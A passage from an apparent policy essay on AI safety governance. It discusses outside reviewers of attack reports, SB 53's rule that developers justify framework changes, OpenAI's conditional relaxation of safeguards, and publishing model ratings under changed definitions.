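However, outside coders need access to private conversations and details of attacks, and they may miss a 15-day reporting deadline. It would be better for them to check reports after submission than to delay them. Outside coders are also scarce. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that no well-established organisations exist to carry out broad reviews, and reply that the company could encourage such organisations by committing to work with them. A regulator should choose the coders, because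 a firm that depends on a developer for its next contract also has a reason to find 50 victims instead of 51.

Publishing a reason for each change is the easiest remedy. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to their framework. OpenAI has a similar rule for one kind of change. It may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if it publicly acknowledges the change, judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the rival.

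A written reason is weak protection by itself, because a skilled writer can justify almost anything. Developers should also publish how their most capable model, released or not, rates under the old and new wording. That would take extra testing, could reveal commercial secrets, and might discourage staff from fixing a bad definition. A developer could limit these drawbacks by giving the full results to a regulator and publishing only whether the rating changed.
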